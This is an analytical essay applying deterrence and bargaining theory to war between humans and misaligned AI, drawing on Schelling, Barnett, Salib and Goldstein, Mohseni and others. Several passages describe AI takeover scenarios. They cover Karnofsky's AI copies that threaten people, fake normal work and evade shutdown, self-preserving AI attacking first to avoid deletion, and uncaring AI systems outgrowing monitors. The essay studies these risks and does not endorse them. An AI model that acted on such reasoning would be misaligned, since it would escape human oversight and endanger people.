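# Does resistance by a weaker side still deter a much stronger one? The record of unequal wars and what it implies for advanced AI

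## What it means for a weaker side to deter a stronger one

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker fear what would follow. Much of the classic writing on it concerns the nuclear powers of the Cold War, which could each destroy the other. The harder case is when one side is much weaker and both expect it to lose. Small states and colonised peoples have often been in that position. Many of them fought anyway, and some inflicted such heavy losses that the stronger side gave up or settled. It is much less clear whether the expectation of such losses can prevent an attack, and whether it still can when the gap in strength becomes very wide. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the theory of war to AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. There, too, it matters whether the harm people could do in return would give such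 systems a reason not to fight.

"Stronger" and "weaker" refer to material capability, such as troops, weapons and industry, not to who wins. The capability gap is the difference between the two sides, and scholars measure it differently. The political scientist T.V. Paul, whose threshold Arreguin-Toft (2001) cites, counts a conflict as asymmetric when one side has at least twice the power of the other. That gap is modest compared with those in the colonial wars, and a finding about two-to-one wars may not hold at a thousand to one.

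### Why a sure loser may still have a threat to make

The economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the opponent wants, while the power to hurt influences the opponent's choices by making some of them painful. One side's strength offsets the other's, so two armies cannot both overpower each other. Both sides can still hurt each other, however, and one side's pain does not reduce the other's. A side with no hope of winning may therefore still be able to bargain by threatening to hurt its opponent.

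For a long time, a side usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do serious harm to the population behind it. In the First World War, the Allies could do nothing decisive to the German population until they had beaten the German army. Schelling argued that nuclear weapons removed that obstacle: "Victory is no longer a prerequisite for hurting the enemy." He found that fighters with bombs and rifles who lived close to their targets could also hurt an enemy without defeating it. Jewish militants in Palestine could not expel the British in the late 1940s, but they could cause enough fear and frustration to influence Britain's decision to leave.

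Even a beaten state can keep some of this power. Schelling points out in *Arms and Influence* (extracted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026) that Germany, Italy and Japan could no longer win once the war had turned against them, but could still make victory more painful for the Allies. Japan's government could order its soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender, or leave them to hold out. The United States wanted the order to surrender, and its ability to kill tens of millions of Japanese was a poor substitute.

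The argument holds only if the attacker has something to lose and believes it can avoid the loss by holding back. Schelling's illustration is a driver who bluffs his way through an intersection. The bluff fails if the other vehicle has nobody in it. In most of his examples of coercion between unequal sides, the stronger side coerces the weaker, as when Caesar held hostages from the tribes of Gaul or General Sheridan attacked Cheyenne winter camps in 1868. Both sides have the power to hurt, but the stronger one generally has more of it.

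### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment threatens costs that exceed the gains of an attack, even if the attack would succeed. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Hawaii during the Cold War is an example of both. Schelling remarks that nobody believed the Soviet Union could take the islands, which is deterrence by denial. But it could clearly destroy people and buildings there, and the United States relied on the threat to do the same in return to prevent that. Poison gas is a clearer case of punishment. The European powers had signed a protocol against chemical weapons in 1925, but according to Schelling, each side held back from using gas in the Second World War because it expected the other to reply in kind.

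The boundary between denial and punishment is less clear than the definitions suggest, and Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, call Western thinking about denial conceptually muddled. This is partly because the meaning of denial has changed. The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography, traces the pair of terms to 1960, when denial meant the ability to deny the other side any gains from its move. Later writers use it to mean making the move infeasible or unlikely to succeed. A country that would burn its own oil wells before an invader reached them practises denial in the original sense but not the later one, since the invasion would still go through. The later wording is more useful for unequal wars because it separates the stronger side's chance of success from what it would lose by succeeding.

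Armed resistance usually combines punishment and denial. An ambush kills soldiers and also loosens the occupier's hold on the road. The article *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* argues that costs matter in denial as well as in punishment. A weaker side often has little choice about which to emphasise. Sten Rynning argued, in a volume summarised by NATO (2021), that after Russia annexed Crimea the alliance had only moderate forces in Eastern Europe, so its posture there rested on punishment. NATO was not the weaker side overall, but its local forces were limited, and a much weaker country faces the same constraint everywhere. This is one reason to accept the warning in Michael Mazarr's chapter *Understanding Deterrence* (2020) against equating the strength of a deterrent with the local military balance. Deterrence also depends on how badly the aggressor wants the prize and on the defender's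 will to carry out its threats.

### Asymmetric conflict, insurgency and suppression

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Andrew Mack, 1975) gives the standard account of how weaker sides win. Mack defines an asymmetric conflict as one in which only one side can invade the other. The occupied side fights a total war, while the occupier, whose survival is not in question, fights a limited one that competes with its other priorities for money and lives. His leading example is Indochina, which France held for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000. The Vietnamese took up guerrilla war after 1946, and by 1954 France had failed to keep Indochina with a force of nearly 200,000.

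Many such conflicts are insurgencies, in which a non-state group wages a long, violent struggle against the authority in power, mainly by guerrilla methods. That authority, whether a home government or an occupier, is called the incumbent. In Algeria, the insurgents of the National Liberation Front (FLN) fought France, the incumbent, from 1954 to 1962. France eventually deployed 400,000 men.

An incumbent wants suppression, the end of a population's ability or will to resist. It can achieve this through control, coercion or killing. The Soviet Union suppressed resistance in Budapest in 1956, and Schelling notes that the example also cowed Poland and other neighbours. France succeeded only locally, when General Massu destroyed the FLN's organisation in the city of Algiers. The insurgents never regained the military initiative, but Massu's methods, which included widespread torture, helped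 turn opinion in France against the war, and the French gave up the struggle within four years.

### Winning, raising the cost, and deterring

Algeria is often cited as proof that the weak can stand up to the strong. At least three different claims hide in that phrase.

One meaning is that the weaker side can win, in the sense of getting what it fought for. The evidence for this is a count of how many wars each side won at a given capability gap. Algeria's FLN got what it fought for without winning militarily, so any such count depends on what the researcher treats as victory.

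The weaker side can also make the war damaging for the stronger side whoever wins, so the relevant evidence is casualties, spending, duration and political damage at home. Military measures alone can mislead. Only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu, the battle France lost in 1954, but by Mack's account the defeat destroyed the French government's political capacity to continue the war.

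Resistance deters a stronger side only if the prospect of such costs keeps it from attacking at all. Lists of wars are a poor guide to whether this happens because they omit the cases where it did. Deterrence failed in every conflict Mack describes, since the stronger side fought, and a successful threat, as Schelling says, is one that nobody has to carry out. The absence of a war doesn't prove much by itself either, because the stronger side may never have wanted to attack. Better evidence would come from records of what leaders expected a war to cost and whether that changed their decision, or from comparisons of similar disputes in which the expected cost differed.

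Resistance can inflict heavy losses on a stronger side without deterring it from later wars. France lost at Dien Bien Phu in May 1954. When the Algerian revolt began that November, the interior minister, François Mitterrand, declared that the only negotiation was war. The French government regarded Algeria as part of France, so it had more at stake there than in Indochina, but a recent and humiliating defeat by guerrillas had not made it any readier to settle.

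### The bargaining model of war

A simple model can show how much protection the prospect of costs should provide. It starts from a puzzle that James Fearon put at the centre of the field in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so some division agreed in advance should usually leave both better off than fighting. Suppose two people can split $100 by agreement, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

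For unequal sides the version in Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, is convenient. Set the value of everything in dispute at 1. The stronger side wins all of it with probability *p*, the weaker side with probability 1 − *p*, and fighting destroys a fraction *d* whoever wins. Then:

- war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the stronger side;
- war is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the weaker side.

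The two sides' payoffs from fighting add up to 1 − *d*. A peaceful deal saves the remaining *d*, which the two can share. The stronger side will reject anything below *p*(1 − *d*), so the weaker side can keep at most 1 − *p*(1 − *d*) in peace. The least it should accept is what it would get by fighting, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These two amounts differ by *d*.

| Chance that the stronger side wins (*p*) | Share destroyed by war (*d*) | Value of war to the stronger side | Least the weaker side should accept | Most the weaker side can keep |
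|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 72% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 97.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Between the top two rows, the weaker side's chance of winning falls by a factor of ten, from 10 percent to 1, but the most it can keep falls by only about a quarter. Between the middle and bottom rows, the destruction falls by a factor of ten, and the most the weaker side can keep falls by six-sevenths. This upper limit equals (1 − *p*) + *pd*, where 1 − *p* is the weaker side's chance of winning and *pd* is the destruction the stronger side must expect in a war that it wins. In the middle row, the chance of winning contributes 1 percentage point and the destruction contributes 19.8. Denial works by lowering *p*, and punishment by raising *d*. As *p* approaches 1, the upper limit approaches *d*, so when defeat is nearly certain, the weaker side's protection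 comes from the destruction the war would cause.

Deterrence in the model can still mean a peace on very bad terms. The weaker side may keep much less than the upper limit. In Powell's set-up, the threatened side keeps everything up to the limit because it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the stronger side makes that offer instead, the weaker side in the middle row is left with 0.8 percent. The limit also does not protect what the weaker side already has. If the weaker side holds half of what is in dispute when *p* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.2, the stronger side prefers war, worth 72 percent, to the 50 percent it now holds, so the weaker side has to give up at least 22 percentage points to avoid war.

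In Fearon's version each side bears its own costs, and only the stronger side's costs raise the weaker side's ceiling. A war that would devastate the weaker side but leave the stronger side untouched does not deter the stronger side, unless it wants the people or the property intact. Fearon also measures costs relative to the stakes, so the same number of dead soldiers is a large cost in a quarrel over a minor colony and a small one in a war for survival. This fits Mack's contrast between limited and total war.

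Bargains inside the range can still fail, chiefly because the sides misjudge each other or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Even without these problems, the arithmetic leaves two questions about *d* open.

One question is whether *d* stays constant as the gap widens. The middle row of the table is based on the assumption that a side with a 99 percent chance of victory still loses a fifth of the prize in taking it. That may be wrong, since whatever makes victory more certain might also reduce the losses. Goldstein excludes vastly superhuman AI from his analysis because he thinks the losses from conflict shrink as the disparity in power approaches its limit. He compares the situation to people stepping on ant-hills.

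The other is whether the stronger side estimates *d* correctly before the war. Mack found that great powers entered these wars confident of victory and saw no need for full mobilisation. Suppose that *p* is 0.99 and that war would destroy 20 percent, but the stronger side expects it to destroy only 2 percent. It will then refuse any offer below 97 percent, although fighting would bring it only 79 percent on average. The weaker side can either give up nearly everything or fight a war that leaves both sides worse off than a deal the stronger side has turned down.

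## The view that the cost of fighting favours a settlement

A stronger side that knows how much a war would destroy, and expects the loss to be large, should prefer a deal. Several writers apply this to misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals people do not want. They add that an attempt to seize power can fail, and that people may then punish the AI. Even an AI that expected to win might lose less by getting the same goods through trade or lawful saving. People can also make violence less worthwhile, for instance by wrecking what the attacker hopes to take.

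Only part of this case depends on retaliation. If a stronger side gains more from trade than from conquest, it will leave the weaker side alone even when the weaker side cannot hurt it, and this is not deterrence. The cost of conflict is what a side loses by fighting instead of settling, so it includes the trade that a war would end. But there is trade to lose only as long as the weaker side has something to sell.

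### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI models, has defended this view in many forum posts. He summarised it in April 2024 on his page of short posts, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020). He thinks no single AI is likely ever to be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects misaligned systems to campaign for legal rights instead, and then to sell their labour and buy property within existing institutions. Barnett compares them to genetically engineered people, who might be smarter than everyone else without trying to overthrow the government.

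Barnett thinks the costs of war discourage it far more than shared values do. He made this point in a debate about *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper whose conclusion he largely rejected. Simple economic models assume that any two strangers have entirely separate goals. Economists have extended these models to firms, countries and alliances, and the models rarely predict that war will be the normal state of affairs. Barnett adds that the models still hold when the parties differ greatly in power. The bargaining model partly supports him, because it leaves room for a deal whatever each side's chance of winning, but the weaker side's share can be tiny.

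Barnett also thinks an AI that plots a takeover runs risks that an AI with a job does not. Someone may discover the plot early, and each ally the AI recruits makes discovery more likely. If the plot fails, people may destroy or punish the AI. A very capable AI could instead earn very high wages. Even an AI that wanted nothing but paperclips could work for a person and spend its pay on paperclips.

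Barnett expects AI systems to respect human property partly to protect themselves. They would need stable laws to make long-term plans, and each generation of AI would eventually become obsolete. A system that helped to rob people because they were old and defenceless would set a precedent that its successors could use against it. Barnett notes that well-run states do not seize the wealth of everyone over 80, although they easily could.

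Barnett's critics reply that misaligned AI systems might obey the law only until they had gathered enough wealth and trust to break it safely, then take what people own and share it among themselves. Barnett accepts that some AIs will coordinate far better than people do, but he doubts that all of them will form a natural coalition against all humans. His argument depends on that doubt being right. It also depends on AI systems seeing an attack on human property as a threat to their own, though they might treat the two as separate.

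Also in 2024, Barnett argued that if AIs become much more capable than people, they could easily join forces and kill us, but would gain almost nothing by it because we would pose no threat to them, just as Jeff Bezos has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his position. This would remove self-defence as a motive for attack, but AIs might still want land, energy or materials. One critic answered that people would have almost no leverage and nothing to trade, and that an AI would get more from mining cities for raw materials than from human labour. Barnett replied that people would live on capital and on pensions set up in advance, as many old people do now. That income would depend on the AI systems continuing to enforce the law.

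If AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's arrives this century, Barnett estimates about a 5 percent chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction. He thinks it highly likely that people will at some point trade with AIs that do not share their exact values.

### When the sides disagree about the odds

The computer engineer Wei Dai challenged Barnett in the April 2024 debate, and their exchange partly inspired Goldstein's paper on war between AI and humanity. Dai imagined an AI that gives itself a 99 percent chance of winning, facing people who give themselves 50 percent. Each side refuses any deal worse than what it expects from war, so together they may demand more than there is to divide.

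In the bargaining model, two sides that disagree about who would win can still settle if they expect war to destroy enough of what is in dispute. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 99 percent, the people put theirs at 50 percent, and both expect war to destroy a fifth of what is in dispute. The AI will then hold out for at least 79.2 percent and the people for at least 40 percent. Those demands add up to 119.2 percent, so no division can satisfy both. A deal becomes possible only if both expect war to destroy at least about a third.

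Barnett granted that human irrationality could start such a war, which he called plausible, with a chance above 10 percent, but not the default. He argued that people already misjudge each other, yet most of them live outside a war zone at any given time, and that replacing one of two irrational sides with a rational one should not make war more likely. Dai answered that people can judge their chances against each other from a long record of wars, but have no such record for wars with AI. This seems fair, since Barnett's comparison holds only if people judge an AI's strength about as well as they judge one another's. Dai also doubted that people could trust a stronger AI to keep its promises, and Goldstein treats both problems as especially likely in conflicts with AI.

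### Peace between unequal powers today

The economist Garett Jones reaches a conclusion similar to Barnett's. In a few posts on Twitter, he suggested that the powerful already coexist with the weak and mostly trade with them, and that this is evidence against disaster from superintelligent AI. The United States could perhaps conquer Mexico, for example, but it would have to control a hostile population and would lose an important trading partner.

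The main objection is that this peace depends on people's work producing most of what an economy makes, since people are hard to steal. Once AI can do the same work, wages fall towards the cost of running the AI, and people have to live off their property, which is much easier to take. A conqueror could then kill or expel the population and have copies of its own AI systems do their work.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, 60 from its people's work and 40 from its land, minerals and machines. A conqueror that drives the people out gets 40. If AI systems can do those people's work at a running cost of 10, the conqueror gets 90. The share of output lost through conquest falls from 60 percent to 10, although neither army has changed. Jones's examples cannot show whether peace would survive that change, because they all come from a world where human work is still the main source of income.

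### Property and contracts for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, agree that trade can keep the peace, but they think the law must first make trade possible. Under current law, an AI system belongs to its owner. An owner who finds it misaligned has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first, and so do people. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

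| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Threatening further punishment adds no deterrence, because the AI already expects deletion. Schelling's condition for deterrence is not met, because the AI cannot avoid deletion by behaving well.

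Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem, because the AI's gain is its owner's loss and the owner will be tempted to take the right back. The scheme is also sensitive to the exact payoffs. It can work when a lone attacker gets 5,000, but at 3,999 no concession is both large enough to satisfy the AI and small enough for people to accept.

They propose instead to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. A single contract not to fight could not be enforced, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it, but small contracts can be. A person might give an AI computing time to use as it liked in return for a vaccine. In their model, each such exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3, and an attack ends all further trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has a total payoff of 5,001, more than it could have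 got by attacking.

That total treats a distant exchange as worth as much as the next one. If each exchange is instead worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 5,000 (3 divided by 0.0006), the same as attacking. At any higher discount rate, no number of exchanges is worth as much as attacking. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, which is true only for very patient sides. The highest discount rate at which trade can match attacking is about 20 percent a year with one exchange a day, and about 3 percent with one a week. These percentages are illustrative because the payoffs are. A side that expects trade to end soon has the same reason to attack as an impatient one. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000 however rich the other side becomes.

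A side that expects to be attacked does best by attacking, even when trade is worth more than attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but think granting AIs these rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

They support the link between trade and peace with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, the two sides still had things to offer each other. In Portugal, however, the Inquisition arrested merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and seized their property. Foreign merchants could not recover their loans from the prisoners and became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants at all. This supports Barnett's claim that robbing one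 group makes other people's property less secure, but the harm to trade did not stop the Inquisition.

The proposal works in the long run only if human labour stays valuable to AI systems. Human labour might stay valuable even if AI systems do every job better, because of comparative advantage, the principle that a job is best left to whoever gives up least by doing it. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour but charges $300, so hiring him saves the lawyer $200. In the same way, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not need chips to live. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark," because people use energy too.

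The proposal fails altogether for the most capable systems, because an arbitrarily powerful AI could win with almost no losses and would need nothing that people could sell. Salib and Goldstein believe an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point. It would need cheap weapons that could kill people before they destroyed their own resources, and leave everything else intact. But the energy example shows that trade could fail well before an AI became that powerful, when it would still lose a lot in a war. People would then have to rely on the damage they could do to deter it.

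### How much people could demand

One critic of Barnett grants that an AI able to eliminate humanity might prefer to negotiate, but asks what people would get from a deal. At most, they could demand as much as the AI would lose by eliminating them. In the bargaining model, this is the most a weaker side can get when the stronger side is certain to win.

The critic thinks the limit falls well short of what people need. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, housing everyone would take around 5 percent of the world's land, and farming now uses 34 percent. An AI would probably lose much less by spreading pathogens, poisoning water or destroying food supplies than by giving up that much land. People could threaten to destroy resources, but the critic doubts that all the world's nuclear weapons would do enough damage to an AI so widely distributed that nobody could switch it off.

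Barnett has argued that a small share need not mean poverty. In his illustration, which is not a forecast, AI systems own 99.99 percent of the universe and people own the rest, yet every person could still be many orders of magnitude richer than today. The critic replies that an AI that wants to expand into space will value resources most at the beginning, when every delay reduces what it can eventually reach, and that people at that stage would need far more than 0.01 percent of what exists.

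The result depends heavily on the critic's assumption that the AI would win. If a war would destroy only 2 percent of what is in dispute, people facing certain defeat could keep at most 2 percent in a settlement. A 10 percent chance that the takeover fails would raise that limit to nearly 12 percent. Barnett's case for a tolerable settlement therefore depends more on his expectation that no AI will be strong enough to be sure of winning than on how destructive a war would be.

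## The view that the deterrent shrinks as the gap widens

The destruction a fight would cause can deter an AI even when people are certain to lose, but this deterrent may shrink as AI improves. A more capable AI might repair damage faster, spread itself more widely and need fewer human workers, so it would lose less of what it stood to gain by fighting.

Aydin Mohseni (2026) formally models this worry in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Biologists call a relationship between two species mutualistic when both do better with it than without it. Mohseni asks whether people and AI can sustain such a relationship once AI is far more capable. His test is whether people remain better off than they were before AI. This is stricter than asking whether there will be a war, because a settlement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave people poorer than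 if AI had never existed.

### How the model works

In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The AI's capability, written κ (kappa), is how much it can produce from that unit towards whatever goal it has. An AI with a capability of 5 can produce at most 5 units of output. The outcome depends on these quantities:

- θ (theta), the AI's independence from humans, is the share of its output that it could keep up without human labour, institutions or infrastructure. At 0 it could produce nothing alone, and at 1 it needs nobody.
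- γ (gamma), the cost people can impose, is the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- x_h is the share of all resources that people need in order to live as well as they did before AI.

AI can also make resources more productive for people. If *s* is that productivity relative to the world before AI, x_h equals 1/*s*, so people who get ten times as much out of an acre or a kilowatt-hour need only a tenth of what they used to have.

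Take an AI that does not care about people at all. If it agrees to leave them a share *x*, it produces κ(1 − *x*). Without an agreement it produces κθ on its own, less the κγ that people can destroy. It therefore gains from an agreement only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ − γ, which rearranges to:

*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

People can stay as well off as before only if x_h is below this limit. The term 1 − θ is what the AI loses if people stop cooperating, and γ is what it loses if they fight back. An AI that could produce 70 percent of its output alone, and would lose a further 5 percent in a fight, would give up at most 35 percent of resources to avoid a breakdown. Capability cancels out because it multiplies both sides. A more capable AI is harder to bargain with only if its capability also raises θ or lowers γ.

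At full independence, θ is 1. The AI then loses nothing from a strike, and γ is the only leverage people have left. A deal that keeps them as well off as before is possible only if γ is greater than x_h. The bargaining model of war gives the same limit for a side that is sure to lose. Mohseni does not count such a deal as mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no people. He sets γ to zero in the rest of his analysis.

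### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Mohseni. Suppose an AI is fully independent, and people can produce ten times as much as before from the same resources, so they need only a tenth as many. Suppose too that people can destroy 1 unit of the AI's output, however capable the AI is.

At a capability of 5, the AI loses half a unit of output by leaving people a tenth of resources and would lose 1 unit in a fight, so it prefers to leave them alone. At a capability of 20, it loses 2 units by leaving them the same tenth but would still lose only 1 in a fight, so it does better by fighting. The two losses are equal at a capability of 10.

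| | Capability (κ) | Productivity in human hands (*s*) | Share people need (x_h) | Output people can destroy | Cost to the AI (γ) | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 20% | Yes |
| Only the AI's capability grows | 20 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 5% | No |
| Human productivity grows as fast | 20 | 40 | 2.5% | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| Damage grows as fast | 20 | 10 | 10% | 4 | 20% | Yes |

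In the bottom two rows, human leverage survives a fourfold rise in capability because another quantity also rises fourfold. In general, leverage survives as long as the output people can destroy, multiplied by *s*, is greater than κ. A widening gap therefore ends deterrence only when capability outgrows both the harm people can do and how well they can use what they keep.

The two sides could still avoid war in the second row, despite the "No", because the AI would rather leave people up to 5 percent of resources than fight. In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, 5 percent would make people about 62 percent as well off as before AI, and they would accept that if a fight would leave them with less. So the first effect of a shrinking deterrent may be worse terms for people rather than war.

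A "Yes" means only that a deal exists, not that it is a good one for people. How the two sides split the gains depends on their bargaining power, which in the model covers advantages such as patience and speed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people no more than it must. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, with γ at zero. A deal that left both sides better off existed in 62.3 percent of them, but an uncaring AI agreed to one in only 36.8 percent. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

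### What is proved and what is assumed

The inequality follows from the definitions in a few lines of algebra. Mohseni assumes that θ rises with capability and that γ falls, and he says he has not shown this. His prediction that human leverage will run out depends on both assumptions.

The case for a rising θ is that AI may learn to do all the work people do, and that robots may take over the supply chain for computing. Mohseni allows that new tasks for people could keep appearing, in which case AI might never become fully independent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI that aimed to preserve itself would have reason to seek independence from people, because this would make it harder for them to shut it down.

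The assumption about γ matters more for deterrence, and it is less secure. Since γ is the damage divided by what the AI could produce, it falls whenever capability grows faster than the damage. That is plausible if people can wreck a fixed number of power stations while the AI keeps building more. But some losses grow with the AI's capability. If an attack has a 15 percent chance of failing, and people would then shut the AI down, attacking reduces its expected output by 15 percent, whether its capability is 5 or 5,000. In the example above, that alone would be enough to protect people at any level of capability. For γ to approach zero, the AI must become almost certain of winning and able to win without much damage. Past wars provide a partial test, because they show whether stronger sides lost proportionately less as their lead grew.

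Mohseni also makes a pessimistic assumption about human productivity in an illustrative path into the future. The AI's capability rises a thousandfold while *s* stays at 3, so people need a third of all resources throughout. People become worse off than they were before AI when the AI could still produce only about a third of its output alone, so the harm comes from its growing bargaining power well before it would come from its independence.

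Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, only an AI that cares about them will keep them as well off as before. How much it must care depends on its goals. If it can always use more resources, and its use for them grows faster than people's, the care required approaches perfect alignment with human interests. Less care is required if there is a limit to the resources it can use.

That care may not last either. AI systems that give resources to people keep less for themselves, so uncaring systems grow faster unless someone penalises them. In Mohseni's model, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the share that caring systems give away. If caring systems give people a tenth of their resources, and monitors catch half of the uncaring systems, the monitors must take at least a fifth of what each caught system has. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they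 catch fewer uncaring systems as those systems spread, and past a tipping point the uncaring systems take over. So even if people rely on alignment, someone must still be able to punish individual systems.

### Why the cost might vanish

Goldstein makes a similar claim without the algebra in his ant-hill comparison, and for that reason he limits his theory to a wide middle range of AI systems with roughly human abilities. Salib and Goldstein call this range moderate power. People can reliably control systems below it, while systems above it could reliably overpower humanity, such as an AI that thinks trillions of times faster than a person. In Mohseni's terms, such a system might have θ = 1 and γ = 0, though certain victory does not by itself bring γ to zero.

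Bengio and colleagues argue that peace depends on the balance of power. In their view, two countries that can destroy each other have a stable peace, but it is no longer safe if one finds a way to destroy the other with near certainty. Like Barnett's critics, they expect a deal with a self-preserving AI to hold only until the AI is able to take over. They also claim, without going through the cases, that strong imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker group.

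Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later joined the AI company Anthropic, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. By defeat he means killing, enslaving or confining everyone.

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. Their numbers might soon reach billions.

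Estimates based on real hardware have since moved towards that figure. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" (range 400,000 to 300 million), though these systems could not fully replace people. A year later, an industry-wide estimate listed on Epoch AI's page *Economic impact of AI* found that memory shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open models.

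Karnofsky thinks AI systems could get around attempts to switch off their servers by persuading or threatening people into renting property and servers for them. They might also fake signs of normal work while using a company's machines for their own purposes. From a safe base, they could build up enough destructive power to make people hesitate to attack, as many small countries have done. At that stage the AI systems would still be weaker than humanity and would rely on deterrence.

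Karnofsky's argument is about who would win. He sets aside why AI systems would attack and does not estimate how much they would lose in winning. He also assumes that AI systems around the world would coordinate against people, which Barnett doubts. A few hundred million AI copies running on human-built power grids and chips might win a war but lose much of their output in the process. The argument is therefore better evidence for a high chance of AI victory than for a low γ. Karnofsky also does not treat disaster as the likely outcome. In a 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he put the chance of things going well at about 50%, even if humanity stays reckless.

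### Whether people would be cheap to keep

Barnett argues that people could live better than today on a very small share of an enormous economy. If so, growth could make all this matter less. Mohseni agrees that growth lowers the share people need, but says it gives an uncaring AI no reason to hand that share over, because the AI still loses output on every unit it leaves to people.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point with a comparison in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose less than half a billionth of the sunlight by leaving a gap for the Earth. That is the same proportion as $77 out of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he is that rich.

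If Yudkowsky's figure is right, even a very weak deterrent could be enough. If people need only half a billionth of all resources, a threat to destroy a billionth of the AI's output is enough to protect them, even when the AI is fully independent. People might be safe if they need very few resources and can do a little harm, but neither condition is enough alone. As Barnett's critic pointed out, however, before AI expands into space people need a far larger share of the resources that exist.

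An AI that does not need people might also simply leave them alone. Barnett has argued that such an AI would have less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that if it can get everything it wants without touching what people have, they lose nothing when bargaining fails, though the relationship would no longer benefit both sides. He thinks this is unlikely if the AI's goals can always absorb more resources. It could then hurt people without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

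Mohseni argues that when very unequal species form lasting partnerships, the weaker partner survives because the stronger one still needs it or controls how it reproduces. This is a reply to people who might take comfort from such partnerships. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, the part of a cell that usually supplies energy, after it acquired another way to do an essential job. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

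Another objection is that institutions will protect people. Property rights for AI systems could support trade, as Salib and Goldstein propose, but in Mohseni's model the gains from trade vanish as the AI stops needing people. Institutions could also make an attack costly, which he counts as part of γ. That cost protects people as long as it stays large relative to what the AI can produce. If the law still binds a powerful AI after people lose their leverage, either another AI enforces it or something inside the AI itself does. In both cases the outcome depends on the values built into an AI. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, people's protection will depend on how much those who control it care about everyone else.

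### An AI that values what people will produce

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion from a different model. He starts with deterrence by punishment. A misaligned AI can buy zinc from people or steal it, and people can pay to punish theft. The AI buys if it expects to be punished for stealing, and people punish theft only if that costs them less than the theft itself. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish and asks what else might restrain it.

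If there are rival AIs of similar strength, people can move some of their production away from whichever takes the most. If there is only one, it may still limit what it takes because it can effectively tax everything people produce in future. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory governments, in which a ruler who expects to collect for many years leaves subjects enough to keep working.

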